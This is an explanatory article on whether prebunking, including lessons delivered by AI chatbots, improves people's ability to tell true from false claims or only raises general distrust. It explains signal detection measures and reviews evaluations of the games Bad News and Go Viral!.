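# Does Prebunking Delivered by AI Improve Discernment or Breed General Distrust?

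## What is prebunking, and how can an AI assistant deliver it?

Prebunking prepares people to resist misleading content before they see it, by warning them about it and showing them how it misleads. Researchers, charities and governments have used it against rumours about vaccines, elections and climate change, in forms ranging from a single paragraph to a browser game. More recently, some researchers have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this work. These models can write a lesson, discuss it with a reader, or do both. People in the field disagree about whether the training helps people tell true claims from false ones or only makes them doubt both.

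### Inoculation theory

Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can build defences before the real one arrives. McGuire proposed that hearing a weakened argument against a belief could similarly prepare people to defend it. He started with "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people almost never hear them attacked, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after meals. People hold truisms confidently but have no practice in defending them, so a forceful attack can greatly reduce that confidence.

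McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois. The students read essays of about 600 words on four health truisms. Supportive essays gave reasons for the belief, while refutational essays raised two objections to it and answered them. For example, one essay on yearly medical check-ups answered the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. Students then read an essay attacking the belief. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 when students had read nothing on the topic and 9.94 when they had read only the attack. It averaged 12.16 when they had first read a refutation of the same objections used in the attack, and 10.54 when they had first read only supportive reasons.

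But when the attack used objections that the refutational essay had not covered, belief fell to 9.96, about as low as with no defence. Combining refutation with supportive reasons kept belief at a little over 11, and McGuire noted that other experiments had found some protection against new objections.

In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. As in the original, lessons that refuted counterarguments protected a belief better than lessons that gave supporting reasons, and better than no lesson. The attack on the belief came two to seven days after the lesson.

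Fransen and colleagues divide the treatment into a threat and a refutation. The threat makes people notice that one of their beliefs is open to attack, and it can come from an explicit warning or from the surprise of running into a counterargument. Practical guides tend to count the weakened example separately, so the usual recipe is a warning, a weakened example and a refutation. Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) call the example a "micro-dose" in *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, a manual from the University of Cambridge, Google's Jigsaw unit and the BBC's development charity.

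*Inoculation Theory and Misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2021) reports that researchers did not try the method on propaganda or online falsehoods until around 2017. One early experiment used a petition, supposedly with more than 30,000 signatures, which denied that there was convincing evidence of harm from human-caused climate change. Before seeing it, some participants read a warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree. Others read a longer version that also explained why this petition, whose listed signatories included Charles Darwin, was unreliable.

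### Kinds of prebunking

Debunking, the older approach, corrects a false claim after people have seen it. The correction may never reach those people, and those it does reach often keep relying on the falsehood, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Prebunking comes before the claim, so someone has to predict what people are about to see. It is unsettled which works better. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites experiments on both sides, some favoring prebunking and others debunking. The two also overlap in practice because, according to Harjani and colleagues, a prebunking lesson can still help someone who has seen a false claim but does not yet believe it.

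Fact-based prebunking refutes a particular expected claim in advance, as the longer warning about the petition did. Technique-based prebunking teaches people about a manipulation technique that recurs across many claims, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others, or the ad hominem attack, which targets the person instead of the argument. The terms vary by guide. Harjani and colleagues use "issue-based" for lessons about a whole false narrative. Commons Library's *A Guide to Prebunking* calls lessons about techniques "logic-based" and adds a source-based kind, which warns people about bad sources.

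McGuire's trouble with new objections explains much of the interest in teaching techniques. A fact-based lesson may protect people well on its own topic, but every new rumour needs a new lesson, and nobody can write one for each. A lesson about fake experts could in principle help with claims that do not exist yet. Teaching a technique also avoids arguments over what counts as fact, so audiences may find it less biased than a fact-check, according to Roozenbeek and van der Linden. But a technique describes how somebody presents a claim, and people also use emotion and appeals to authority to present true claims, such as a hurricane warning that rightly frightens people.

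The format, passive or active, is a separate choice. A passive format, such as an article, infographic or video, provides all the content, and people only have to read or watch. The best-known videos run for about a minute and a half and can be shown as advertisements on YouTube. An active format requires people to do something, which in McGuire's time could mean writing their own refutation and today usually means playing a game. Harjani and colleagues expect more involvement to produce larger and longer-lasting effects, though fewer people will finish a game than glance at a post. A conversation with a chatbot is active because the user has to reply.

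### How *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* work

*Bad News* is a free browser game that the University of Cambridge and DROG, a Dutch organisation that works against disinformation, released in 2018. The player takes the part of a fake-news producer who starts out as an anonymous social media user and tries to build an empire. The game has six levels, one for each technique:

- impersonating a person or organisation
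- stirring up emotion
- polarising groups
- spreading conspiracy theories
- discrediting opponents
- trolling, or baiting people into a reaction

At each step the player picks from a few options, and the most important choice is which invented story to post. These choices change two meters, one for followers and one for credibility. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, a player whose credibility drops to zero loses, and a player who gets through all six techniques with some credibility left wins, with the number of followers as the final score. Since having followers isn't enough to win, the player has to think about what makes a falsehood believable. Players earn a badge for each technique, and the whole game takes about 15 minutes.

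The parts of inoculation are still roughly there. The misleading posts serve as weakened examples, and the player learns how the trick works instead of seeing a particular claim refuted. However, the player practises making misleading posts rather than telling them apart from honest ones. Many other games do train that skill. Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 games in *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* and found that most put judging content ahead of prebunking.

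*Go Viral!*, which the UK Cabinet Office helped develop, has almost the same design and takes about five minutes. It deals only with misinformation about Covid-19 and covers three techniques: fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. The player collects likes instead of followers and earns no badges. Researchers dispute whether either game improves discernment, the ability to judge true claims as more credible than false ones.

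### Where AI comes in

Neither game needs a language model, and most of the published evidence on prebunking comes from games, videos and other material that involves no AI. An AI system can be used for prebunking in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the lesson happens live.

The simplest way to deliver prebunking with AI is to have the model write a text. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, gave a model a human-written article that promoted an election rumour and asked it for a prebunking article in response. They revised the prompt until the result needed no edits, then reused the same prompt, along with official guidance on election security, for five rumours, including claims about hacking and voting machines. Voters in the study read a finished page that was not tailored to them, and they never interacted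 with the model.

A chatbot can also deliver the same material in conversation. In a later experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) delivered matched content either as an article or through a chatbot. Researchers decide the content of this kind of scripted chatbot in advance, but users can ask for clarification or follow up on a point.

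A freer design turns the chatbot into a debating partner. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built one called Forty on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Forty presents the user with a misconception, such as one about exercise and mental health, and keeps asking questions while the user works out a reply. The study follows McGuire closely, even using the same 15-point scale, but the user does much of the refuting and every conversation is different. Szabó and colleagues also mention a game in which the player tries out misinformation tactics on a simulated public of language-model agents, so games and chatbots are already less distinct than they were.

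An AI assistant could also give users feedback on their own judgements. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a fact-checking chatbot discussed a photograph with US participants that supposedly supported a claim about 200,000 Amish voters registering to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The chatbot asked why the picture might match the claim. It then showed an excerpt from the article where the picture first appeared, which described a 2020 parade in Ohio, and asked the participant to compare the two. After the participant answered, it pointed out that the state and year didn't match. This is partly debunking, because the user has already seen the claim. It works as prebunking only if the user applies the same checks to the next claim.

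Finally, an assistant can include a warning in an ordinary answer. Someone who asks whether a supplement helps with sleep might also be told that sellers of such products often quote doctors who do not exist. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in chatbot conversations, distinguishes warnings given when a user needs them from lessons given in advance, and treats the best timing as a question for testing. According to the paper, it is also unclear whether prebunking carries over to a live conversation in which helpful and manipulative passages alternate.

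A technique-based lesson in a chat could be short. Suppose a user says that an uncle keeps forwarding health posts and asks how to spot the bad ones. The assistant answers: "You'll probably see some that rely on a fake expert. Here's one I made up: 'Dr Hale, a leading scientist, says a spoonful of clay each morning clears the lungs.' You can't tell from the post what Hale studies, and it may have nothing to do with lungs." Then it offers a second invented post, in which "nine top surgeons" recommend a pillow for back pain, and asks what is wrong with it. The user replies that nobody names the surgeons. "Right," the assistant answers, "and there's no study to look up either." The first reply contains the warning, the weakened example and the refutation, and the second post adds practice with feedback.

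### Two hopes and a worry

One hope is that AI can deliver prebunking at scale. Without it, experts have to notice each new rumour, write a weakened version and refute it, and rumours spread faster than experts can do this. Betsy Sinclair, a political scientist who worked on both election studies, says in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that AI has made fiction cheaper to produce, while verified information is still expensive. A model that turns trusted facts into a finished lesson would narrow that cost gap.

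The other hope is that a chatbot can tailor the lesson to each person. A video is the same for everyone, and Szabó and colleagues observe that older inoculation methods usually don't account for people's prior beliefs or how they react during the lesson. A chatbot can change its tone or approach partway through.

The worry is that prebunking will also make people doubt true claims. The user in the invented chat, for example, might also ignore a leaflet from the local clinic because it quotes a professor. This would be general distrust, meaning lower belief in both true and false claims without better discernment. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that failing to believe the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. People who reject sound evidence about Covid-19 vaccines may refuse them, whereas the myth that 5G towers cause the disease led people to vandalise towers. *A misinformation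 playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news, so they may have little trust to lose.

Even the 1961 data contain a faint hint of the problem. When McGuire's students read only a refutational essay and no attack followed, their belief in the truism averaged 11.30, compared with 12.44 when they read nothing, though the difference was not statistically significant.

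## How can better judgement be told apart from general distrust?

People who believe fewer false claims after a prebunking lesson may have become more discerning or just more distrustful in general. A test that contains only false claims can't distinguish between these, yet researchers have often used such tests. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) object in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that people may do well on them simply because they distrust all news.

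A test therefore needs true claims as well as false ones. Researchers can then analyse the answers with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces it to wartime studies of radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip on the screen was a plane or static. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the similar examples of doctors reading an unclear test result and juries judging a doubtful defendant. In each case, the number of right answers depends on both how well people can tell the two possibilities apart and how cautious they are.

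### Hits, false alarms and a movable cut-off

Suppose people judge 20 true claims and 20 false ones as "true" or "false". A true claim judged true is a hit, and a false claim judged true is a false alarm. Someone who accepts 16 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.40. The rates of misses (true claims judged false) and correct rejections (false claims judged false) add no information, because they are one minus the hit rate and one minus the false alarm rate, respectively.

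Both the share of true items people believe and the share of false items they believe are necessary. On a test with 20 true and 20 false items, a person who answers "true" every time gets 20 out of 40, and so does a person who answers "false" every time. Neither has any discernment, but the total score doesn't show which one believes everything and which believes nothing.

Some authors, such as Stafford, define a hit the other way round, as correctly flagging a false story. Growing suspicion raises the hit rate under that definition and lowers it under the one used here.

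In the theory, each claim gives a person an impression of truth, from very weak to very strong. True claims usually give a stronger impression than false ones, but some true claims sound odd and some false ones sound sensible. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with false claims on the left and true claims on the right. The person sets a cut-off and answers "true" to any claim that falls above it.

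Discernment is the distance between the curves, and response bias is the position of the cut-off. Someone who moves the cut-off to the right will reject more false claims and more true ones, with the curves exactly where they were. The two standard measures are:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. So d' is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. When people reject true claims as often as they accept false ones, c is zero. A positive c means they lean towards rejecting claims, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting them.

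A hit rate of 1 or a false alarm rate of 0 makes d' infinite, so researchers adjust perfect scores slightly. One common rule turns 10 hits out of 10 into a rate of 0.95. The formulas assume that both curves are normal distributions with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d' can change when only the cut-off has moved.

### Three invented groups

The groups in this table take the same test. One has had no lesson, and the other two have had different lessons.

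| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hits minus false alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Pure distrust | 0.70 | 0.284 | 0.416 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Real gain | 0.80 | 0.284 | 0.516 | 1.41 | −0.14 |

For the control group, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d' of 1.095, and minus half their sum gives a c of −0.294. Both lessons cut the false alarm rate to 0.284, so they would look equally good on a test with only false claims. But the distrustful group also stopped believing a tenth of the true claims, and its d' did not change while its cut-off moved by about 0.32 of a standard deviation.

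Subtracting false alarms from hits is a risky way to measure judgement, as the fourth column shows. The difference rises from 0.400 to 0.416 when people only become more distrustful, which could be mistaken for better judgement. More distrust can also lower the difference. If the group became stricter still, with hits at 0.50 and the same d', false alarms would be about 0.137 and the difference only 0.363.

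The last column can mislead in a different way. In the group with a real gain, belief in true claims stayed at 0.80, yet c rose from −0.29 to −0.14. The measure c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves. False claims had become less convincing, so their curve moved to the left and the midpoint moved half as far, while the cut-off stayed where it was. A stricter c therefore does not prove harm, and anyone who reports one should also say whether the hit rate fell.

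In practice, a lesson can improve judgement and also increase distrust. If people had a hit rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.20 after a lesson, d' would rise to about 1.52, but they would believe fewer true claims than before. Whether that result is better overall depends partly on how common falsehoods are.

### The first use on fake news

Batailler, Brannon and colleagues were the first to apply the theory to fake news, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. They reanalysed two experiments in which Americans judged political headlines and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The original researchers had found that people who did well on the puzzles were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, whichever party the headline favoured, and concluded that people fall for fake news more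 from lazy thinking than from partisan bias.

Batailler and colleagues found evidence of both better judgement and general distrust. People with higher puzzle scores had a higher d'. They were also somewhat more inclined to call headlines fake in general, though this was significant in only one of the two experiments and in the combined data. General suspicion may therefore explain part of their success at rejecting fakes. Politics also affected c, as people were more inclined to call a headline fake, whether or not it was, when it went against their own side.

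The same team looked at two experiments on repetition. People who had already seen a headline were more likely to call it real, whether or not it was, and in one experiment they were also worse at telling real from fake. An average rating of fake headlines would have mixed these two effects.

Researchers have since used the approach in large surveys. *The Role of News Consumption in (Mis)Information Identification* (Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers, 2026) measured discernment and response bias separately among 19,037 people in 19 countries, using statements about Russia's war against Ukraine. People who relied on newspapers showed better discernment of both pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements.

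### Ratings and the area under the curve

Many studies ask people to rate how reliable a post seems, for example on a scale from 1 to 7, instead of asking for a yes or no. The usual summary of these ratings is the discernment gap, the mean rating of true claims minus the mean rating of false ones. Guay and colleagues recommend comparing this gap between people who had the lesson and people who didn't, then checking true and false claims separately to see where any change came from.

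Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, reject the gap as a measure of discernment, arguing that a rating depends on how people use the scale as well as on what they think. Higham gives the example of his move from Canada, where undergraduate essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where 62% was more typical. He had to lower his first batch of marks, although his opinion of the essays hadn't changed.

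Such habits don't cancel out when one average is subtracted from another. Higham and colleagues modelled people whose discernment never changed, with the bell curves for true and false claims always one standard deviation apart. A seven-point scale needs six cut-offs, one for each step up. When these were evenly spread around the midpoint, true claims averaged 4.499 and false ones 3.501, a gap of 0.997 before rounding. Stricter cut-offs produced a gap of 1.184. When people mostly answered 1 or 7, the gap reached 2.180, more than twice the original.

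They recommend the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the ratings, not their numerical values. To draw one, a researcher treats each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off for "true". In the evenly spread case, counting only 7s as "true" gives a hit rate of 0.023 and a false alarm rate of 0.001. Counting 6s as well gives 0.159 and 0.023, and counting 5s too gives 0.500 and 0.159. The researcher continues down the scale until every answer counts as "true" and both rates are 1.

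The researcher plots these pairs with false alarms along the bottom and hits up the side. If people guess, the points lie on a diagonal line. As discernment improves, the curve through the points bows further towards the top left corner, where someone would accept every true claim and no false ones. Stricter answers move the points along the curve towards the bottom left, without changing how far it bows.

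The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how far the curve bows. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. In the evenly spread case, joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.74. The area under the true curve is about 0.76, but the straight lines cut off a little of it, so AUC varies slightly with the position of the points. Across the three cases that Higham and colleagues modelled, AUC varied by 0.019, while the discernment gap varied by 1.183.

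AUC also avoids the assumption of equal spreads that d' needs. For response bias, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham use a companion measure called B″D, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when people are stricter:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

Here H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. The three invented groups would have B″D scores of about −0.45, 0.04 and −0.23, which rank in the same order as their c values, so B″D also rises when only belief in falsehoods falls.

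Another option is to turn ratings into true-or-false answers. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, a 2024 plan for a pooled analysis, treats 1 and 2 on a four-point scale as "false" and 3 and 4 as "true". On scales with a midpoint, it drops the middle answers. This makes studies with different scales comparable but loses information about how confident people were.

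The criticism matters more for ratings than for yes-or-no answers. With yes-or-no answers and the control group's d' of 1.10, no cut-off could push the difference between hits and false alarms above 0.416, so distrust alone could not explain a large rise. Ratings leave much more room for error. In one experiment on *Bad News*, for example, Higham and colleagues found that the discernment gap widened after the game but AUC did not significantly change. The separate check that Guay and colleagues advise would reveal any fall in belief in true claims, but not whether a wider gap came from better discernment or from a new way of using the scale.

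### What a stricter score can mean

If a study finds that people became stricter but no more discerning, they may find the claims just as plausible as before and have only moved their cut-off, so that they want more evidence before answering "true". Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that a game could cause this merely by drawing attention to fake news, without teaching players anything about how manipulation works.

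People may instead keep the same cut-off but find all claims less plausible, including true ones. Moving both bell curves 0.32 of a standard deviation to the left gives the same hit and false alarm rates as moving the cut-off 0.32 to the right. A researcher therefore can't separate the two explanations using those rates alone and would need other evidence, such as people's reasons for their answers.

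A lesson could make true claims seem less plausible in at least two ways. People might start seeing manipulation where there is none. Or they might correctly notice it in true stories, since reputable newspapers also write emotional headlines and, according to research that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite, covered Covid-19 in a highly polarised way. In the second case, people have learned to recognise the techniques but wrongly take them as a sign that the story is false.

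The test itself may also change how people use the scale. In most of the early game studies, false items far outnumbered true ones. People who rate mostly false posts may work out that a low rating is usually right and rate more harshly the second time. Mathematically, this is also a shift in the cut-off, but there is little reason to expect it to last outside the study. A control group that takes both tests without the lesson should become harsher in the same way, which is one reason a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence on its own.

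### Spotting a technique and judging truth

After a technique-based lesson, researchers can ask participants whether a post uses a manipulation technique or whether it is true. The answers can differ, because a true hurricane warning may appeal to fear. A plain sentence such as "The town's bridge opened in 1931" may also be false. Someone who has learnt the lesson well should recognise the emotional appeal in the warning and still be able to believe it.

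Participants in the *Bad News* experiments rated how reliable posts were, while those in the main study of *Go Viral!* rated how manipulative the posts were.

Tests of whether people recognise manipulation techniques also need to measure both hits and false alarms. Higham and colleagues criticise an experiment in which people watched a short video about a technique, such as the false dichotomy, and then chose from a list the technique used in a statement. The viewers did better than people who had not seen the video. But every statement contained a technique, so without neutral statements for comparison, the experiment could not show whether viewers would also find false dichotomies in ordinary sentences.

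Being good at spotting manipulation techniques helps people judge truth only if false claims use those techniques more than true ones do. In a study, researchers control this difference through their choice of test items. If every false post uses a manipulation technique and no true post does, a person can score perfectly just by looking for the techniques. That score is weak evidence of how well they would judge posts on a social media feed, where true posts use the techniques too. Stafford has a similar worry about studies whose false items carry clear but unrealistic signs of being false.

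Pooling studies can blur the distinction further. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reversed the manipulativeness ratings from *Go Viral!* and treated "not at all manipulative" as "true". This made the studies comparable, but a player who correctly noticed an emotional appeal in a true post would be marked wrong.

### Where people start

Whether stricter judgement is a problem depends on how strict people were to begin with. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng give three reasons why someone might accept a falsehood: poor discernment, a low threshold for believing anything, and a lower threshold for claims that suit their own views (myside bias). A higher threshold might help people who accept almost everything they read. Gawronski and colleagues want researchers to identify which problem people have before designing a remedy, and they say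 no remedy should ever reduce discernment.

The largest body of evidence suggests that people in experiments are not especially gullible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effects from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, none of whom had received an intervention. In 298 of the 303 effects, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. The average difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations.

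Pfänder and Altay then compared how far ratings of true news fell short of the top of the scale with how far ratings of false news rose above the bottom. In one illustration, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36, so the errors were 0.40 and 0.36. Across all the studies, errors on true news were larger by 0.32 standard deviations, a small difference, and 203 of the 303 effects were in that direction. Most of the data consisted of averages, from which d' and c can't be calculated, but both measures supported the main findings in the studies with individual answers. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* likewise argues that people are quite good at telling true from false and that gullibility is not the main source of inaccurate beliefs.

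Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but found no clear bias in either direction for news that suited their side. A lesson might make people more sceptical of the other side's news and less sceptical of their own side's, and the two changes could cancel out in an average c.

The results also depend on how the headlines are chosen. Most of the studies took false news from fact-checking websites, which may pick stories that are unusually easy to doubt. Three papers collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Discernment was lower in these studies, and people made the opposite error, believing false headlines more than they doubted true ones. All three used American participants, so it is unclear how people elsewhere would judge an ordinary day's news.

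If people do start out slightly strict, more suspicion increases their rejection of true claims more than their rejection of false ones. The control group in the table was lenient, and by becoming stricter it rejected 10 more of every 100 true claims and about 12 more of every 100 false ones. A group that started where the distrustful group ended, and then lowered its hit rate to 0.50 with the same d', would reject 20 more of every 100 true claims and about 15 more of every 100 false ones.

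## Did the first prebunking games sharpen judgement or only raise suspicion?

The team that developed *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* reported that both games made players better at spotting misinformation. In 2023, two outside groups found that players had mostly become more inclined to rate any post as misinformation, with little or no gain in discernment. Much of the disagreement concerns true posts, because the first evaluations included few of them and sometimes left them out of the main results.

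### The original evaluations

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, tested *Bad News* on people who came to the game's website, some through BBC coverage. About 14,000 players answered a voluntary survey inside the game both before and after playing. Three quarters were men, and most leaned left. The study had no control group.

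Players rated the reliability of the same few tweets each time, on a scale from 1 to 7. One false tweet came from an account imitating the television company HBO and claimed that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. Another, from an invented news site, claimed that a small group of rich bankers was manipulating the price of Bitcoin. The two true tweets, from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would officially happen in 2019, which was then the plan.

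Roozenbeek and van der Linden included the true tweets to check for general distrust. Ratings of the true tweets fell by no more than 0.04 standard deviations, while ratings of the three false tweets fell by at least 0.30.

In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) added a control group by randomly assigning 198 people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris* for 15 minutes. On average, ratings of 18 invented false posts fell by 0.45 points after *Bad News* and 0.09 points after *Tetris*, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. People also rated three true posts, but the paper doesn't report those results. Basol and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the game helped people recognise real news.

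They also found that *Bad News* players became more confident in their ratings, but only if those ratings had moved in the right direction. Every post in the analysis was false, so any lower rating counted as an improvement.

*Towards psychological herd immunity* (Basol, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of *Go Viral!* that used equal numbers of true and false posts about Covid-19. Participants rated how manipulative each post was without seeing its source. In a survey of 1,771 players, which had no control group, the average rating for false posts rose from 5.61 to 6.07 out of 7, while the average for true posts hardly changed, from 2.63 to 2.66.

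The second study, by the designers of *Go Viral!*, was a randomised trial with 1,777 people, run in English, French and German. Participants played the game, played *Tetris* or read UNESCO infographics about misinformation, then rated the same nine true and nine false posts again. Compared with *Tetris*, the game made false posts seem more manipulative by 0.37 points and true posts by 0.36. The infographics raised ratings of false posts by only 0.10 points, but did not raise ratings of true posts.

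### The reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked for evaluations of fake-news games that included ratings of both true and false items and had raw data they could obtain. They screened 41 papers in March 2022 and kept five, four about *Bad News* and one about *Go Viral!*. The designers of the two games and their colleagues wrote all five.

They calculated each person's AUC before and after the game. For response bias, they averaged each person's B″D over the six cut-offs on the scale. Individual scores are rough with so few posts. With two true tweets and three false ones, for example, a person's AUC depends on only six pairs.

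The table gives some of the averages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Study | Activity | People | AUC before and after | B″D before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | *Bad News* | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91* | −0.09 → 0.04* |
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 trial | *Bad News* | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24* |
| Same trial | *Tetris* | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
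| Basol and colleagues, 2021 survey | *Go Viral!* | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90* | 0.03 → 0.13* |
| Same paper, randomised trial | *Go Viral!* | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89* | 0.05 → 0.21* |
| Same trial | *Tetris* | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86* | 0.08 → 0.11 |

In the 2020 trial, *Bad News* players became clearly stricter in judging posts, and they also believed the three unreported true posts less. Their ability to tell true posts from false ones, measured by AUC, did not change significantly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found the same pattern in two experiments that followed *Bad News* players for several weeks.

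In the *Go Viral!* trial, discernment appeared to improve both in people who played the game and in those who played *Tetris*. The trial's "after" figures average two tests, one straight after the game and one a week later. AUC among *Go Viral!* players did not change straight after the game. It rose in both groups a week later, when people rated a new set of posts. These posts were probably easier to judge, since both groups rated the true ones higher and the false ones lower than those in the earlier set.

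This trial contains a hint of a more selective effect. At the one-week test, *Go Viral!* players accepted about as many true posts as the *Tetris* group and slightly fewer false ones. Basol and colleagues had also found that players still rated false posts as more manipulative than the *Tetris* group did, but that the two groups no longer differed significantly on true posts. However, the researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks about the game, which may have left a more careful group of players.

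In several of the studies, false alarms fell more than hits, but this can happen just because people become stricter. Researchers once mistook the same pattern in police line-ups for better judgement. They thought witnesses did better when shown one person at a time, because this reduced wrong identifications more than correct ones, but ROC analysis later favoured showing everyone together.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then pooled the before-and-after changes from eight groups that played one of the games and five control groups. Discernment (AUC) rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the game groups and 0.09 in the control groups, but the difference was not significant. Strictness (B″D) rose by 0.57 in the game groups and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference. They concluded that the games made people stricter without improving discernment.

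The evidence that the games made players stricter is stronger than the evidence that they did not improve discernment. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for the games' extra effect on AUC, a range that includes both no effect and a modest benefit.

### Were the true tweets too obvious?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham limit their conclusion to studies in which "comparable true and fake news items were used". This excludes the 2019 study, which had about three quarters of all the participants and found a highly significant rise in AUC. They argue that that study's two true tweets were too well known to test whether the game spreads distrust.

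Before the game, players gave the true tweets an average of 6.10 out of 7 and the false ones 2.61. About 60% of the ratings of true tweets were 7s, compared with about 10% in the 2020 trial, where one of the true posts was about television ratings for the Super Bowl. Someone who has read about Trump's wall for two years will probably still believe the plan is real after playing a game about fake news, but may well become more doubtful about a claim about *Game of Thrones*. With true tweets this familiar, general suspicion would look like better judgement, because the only claims people were unsure about were false.

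AUC doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for people rating every claim more strictly but not for suspicion that affects only unfamiliar claims. The 2019 survey also showed the tweets' sources, so some players may have trusted the true tweets only because they recognised the newspapers.

The objection to the 2019 study is therefore fair, but discernment may still have improved in the other studies. The rise in AUC in 2019 was only 0.03, or 0.17 standard deviations, and several studies with less obvious posts found rises of 0.01 to 0.03. A trial with 96 players would often miss an effect that small. In all four comparisons with a *Tetris* group that took the same tests, AUC rose more among players of *Bad News* or *Go Viral!*, by 0.01 to 0.03. Those differences are too small to distinguish from chance, but they are also weak grounds for saying that the games have no effect on discernment.

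Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did not preregister their reanalysis either, and they did not set a rule for when true and false items count as comparable. They identified the problem by examining the items and ratings in each study. A test would be more convincing if it used more true posts and the researchers planned from the start to analyse them.

### Four student replications

Graham, Skov and colleagues ran such a test at the University of Victoria in Canada, reported in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023). Four teams of undergraduates each repeated the 2020 trial with updated tweets suited to Canadian readers. They showed participants eight true tweets and 24 false ones, and asked how true or accurate each was instead of how reliable. Across the four teams, 180 students played *Bad News* and 173 played *Tetris*.

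All four teams confirmed the original result that *Bad News* lowers belief in false tweets, but belief in true tweets also fell in all four. Across the teams, ratings fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. AUC, which measures discernment, did not change significantly, and a Bayesian comparison after the games favoured no effect on discernment by about eight to one. B″D, which measures response bias, rose much more after *Bad News* than after *Tetris*.

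These results also bear on whether *Bad News* makes people doubt well-known true posts. Tweets that people first rated 5 or higher lost more than tweets they first rated 4, even when Graham and colleagues counted only ratings of 6 or 7 as high. If the game mainly affected claims that people were unsure about, the tweets first rated 4 should have lost the most. However, high ratings have more room to fall, and a tweet that someone rates 6 may still be much less familiar than a news story that has run for two years.

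The replications had weaknesses too. If the game had lowered belief in false tweets by the amount observed and left belief in true tweets unchanged, the study would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. It would have been even less likely to detect a fall that was only slightly larger for false tweets than for true ones. Graham and colleagues therefore claim only that belief in true tweets clearly fell, not that the two effects are equal.

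They also warn that players may only have changed how they used the rating scale, not what they believed, and suggest asking people to explain their ratings or to use several scales. This doubt applies to both the true and the false tweets, so lower ratings don't prove that players came to distrust the truth or to resist misinformation. Players could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, and Graham and colleagues doubt that players would be more sceptical of posts they saw the next day.

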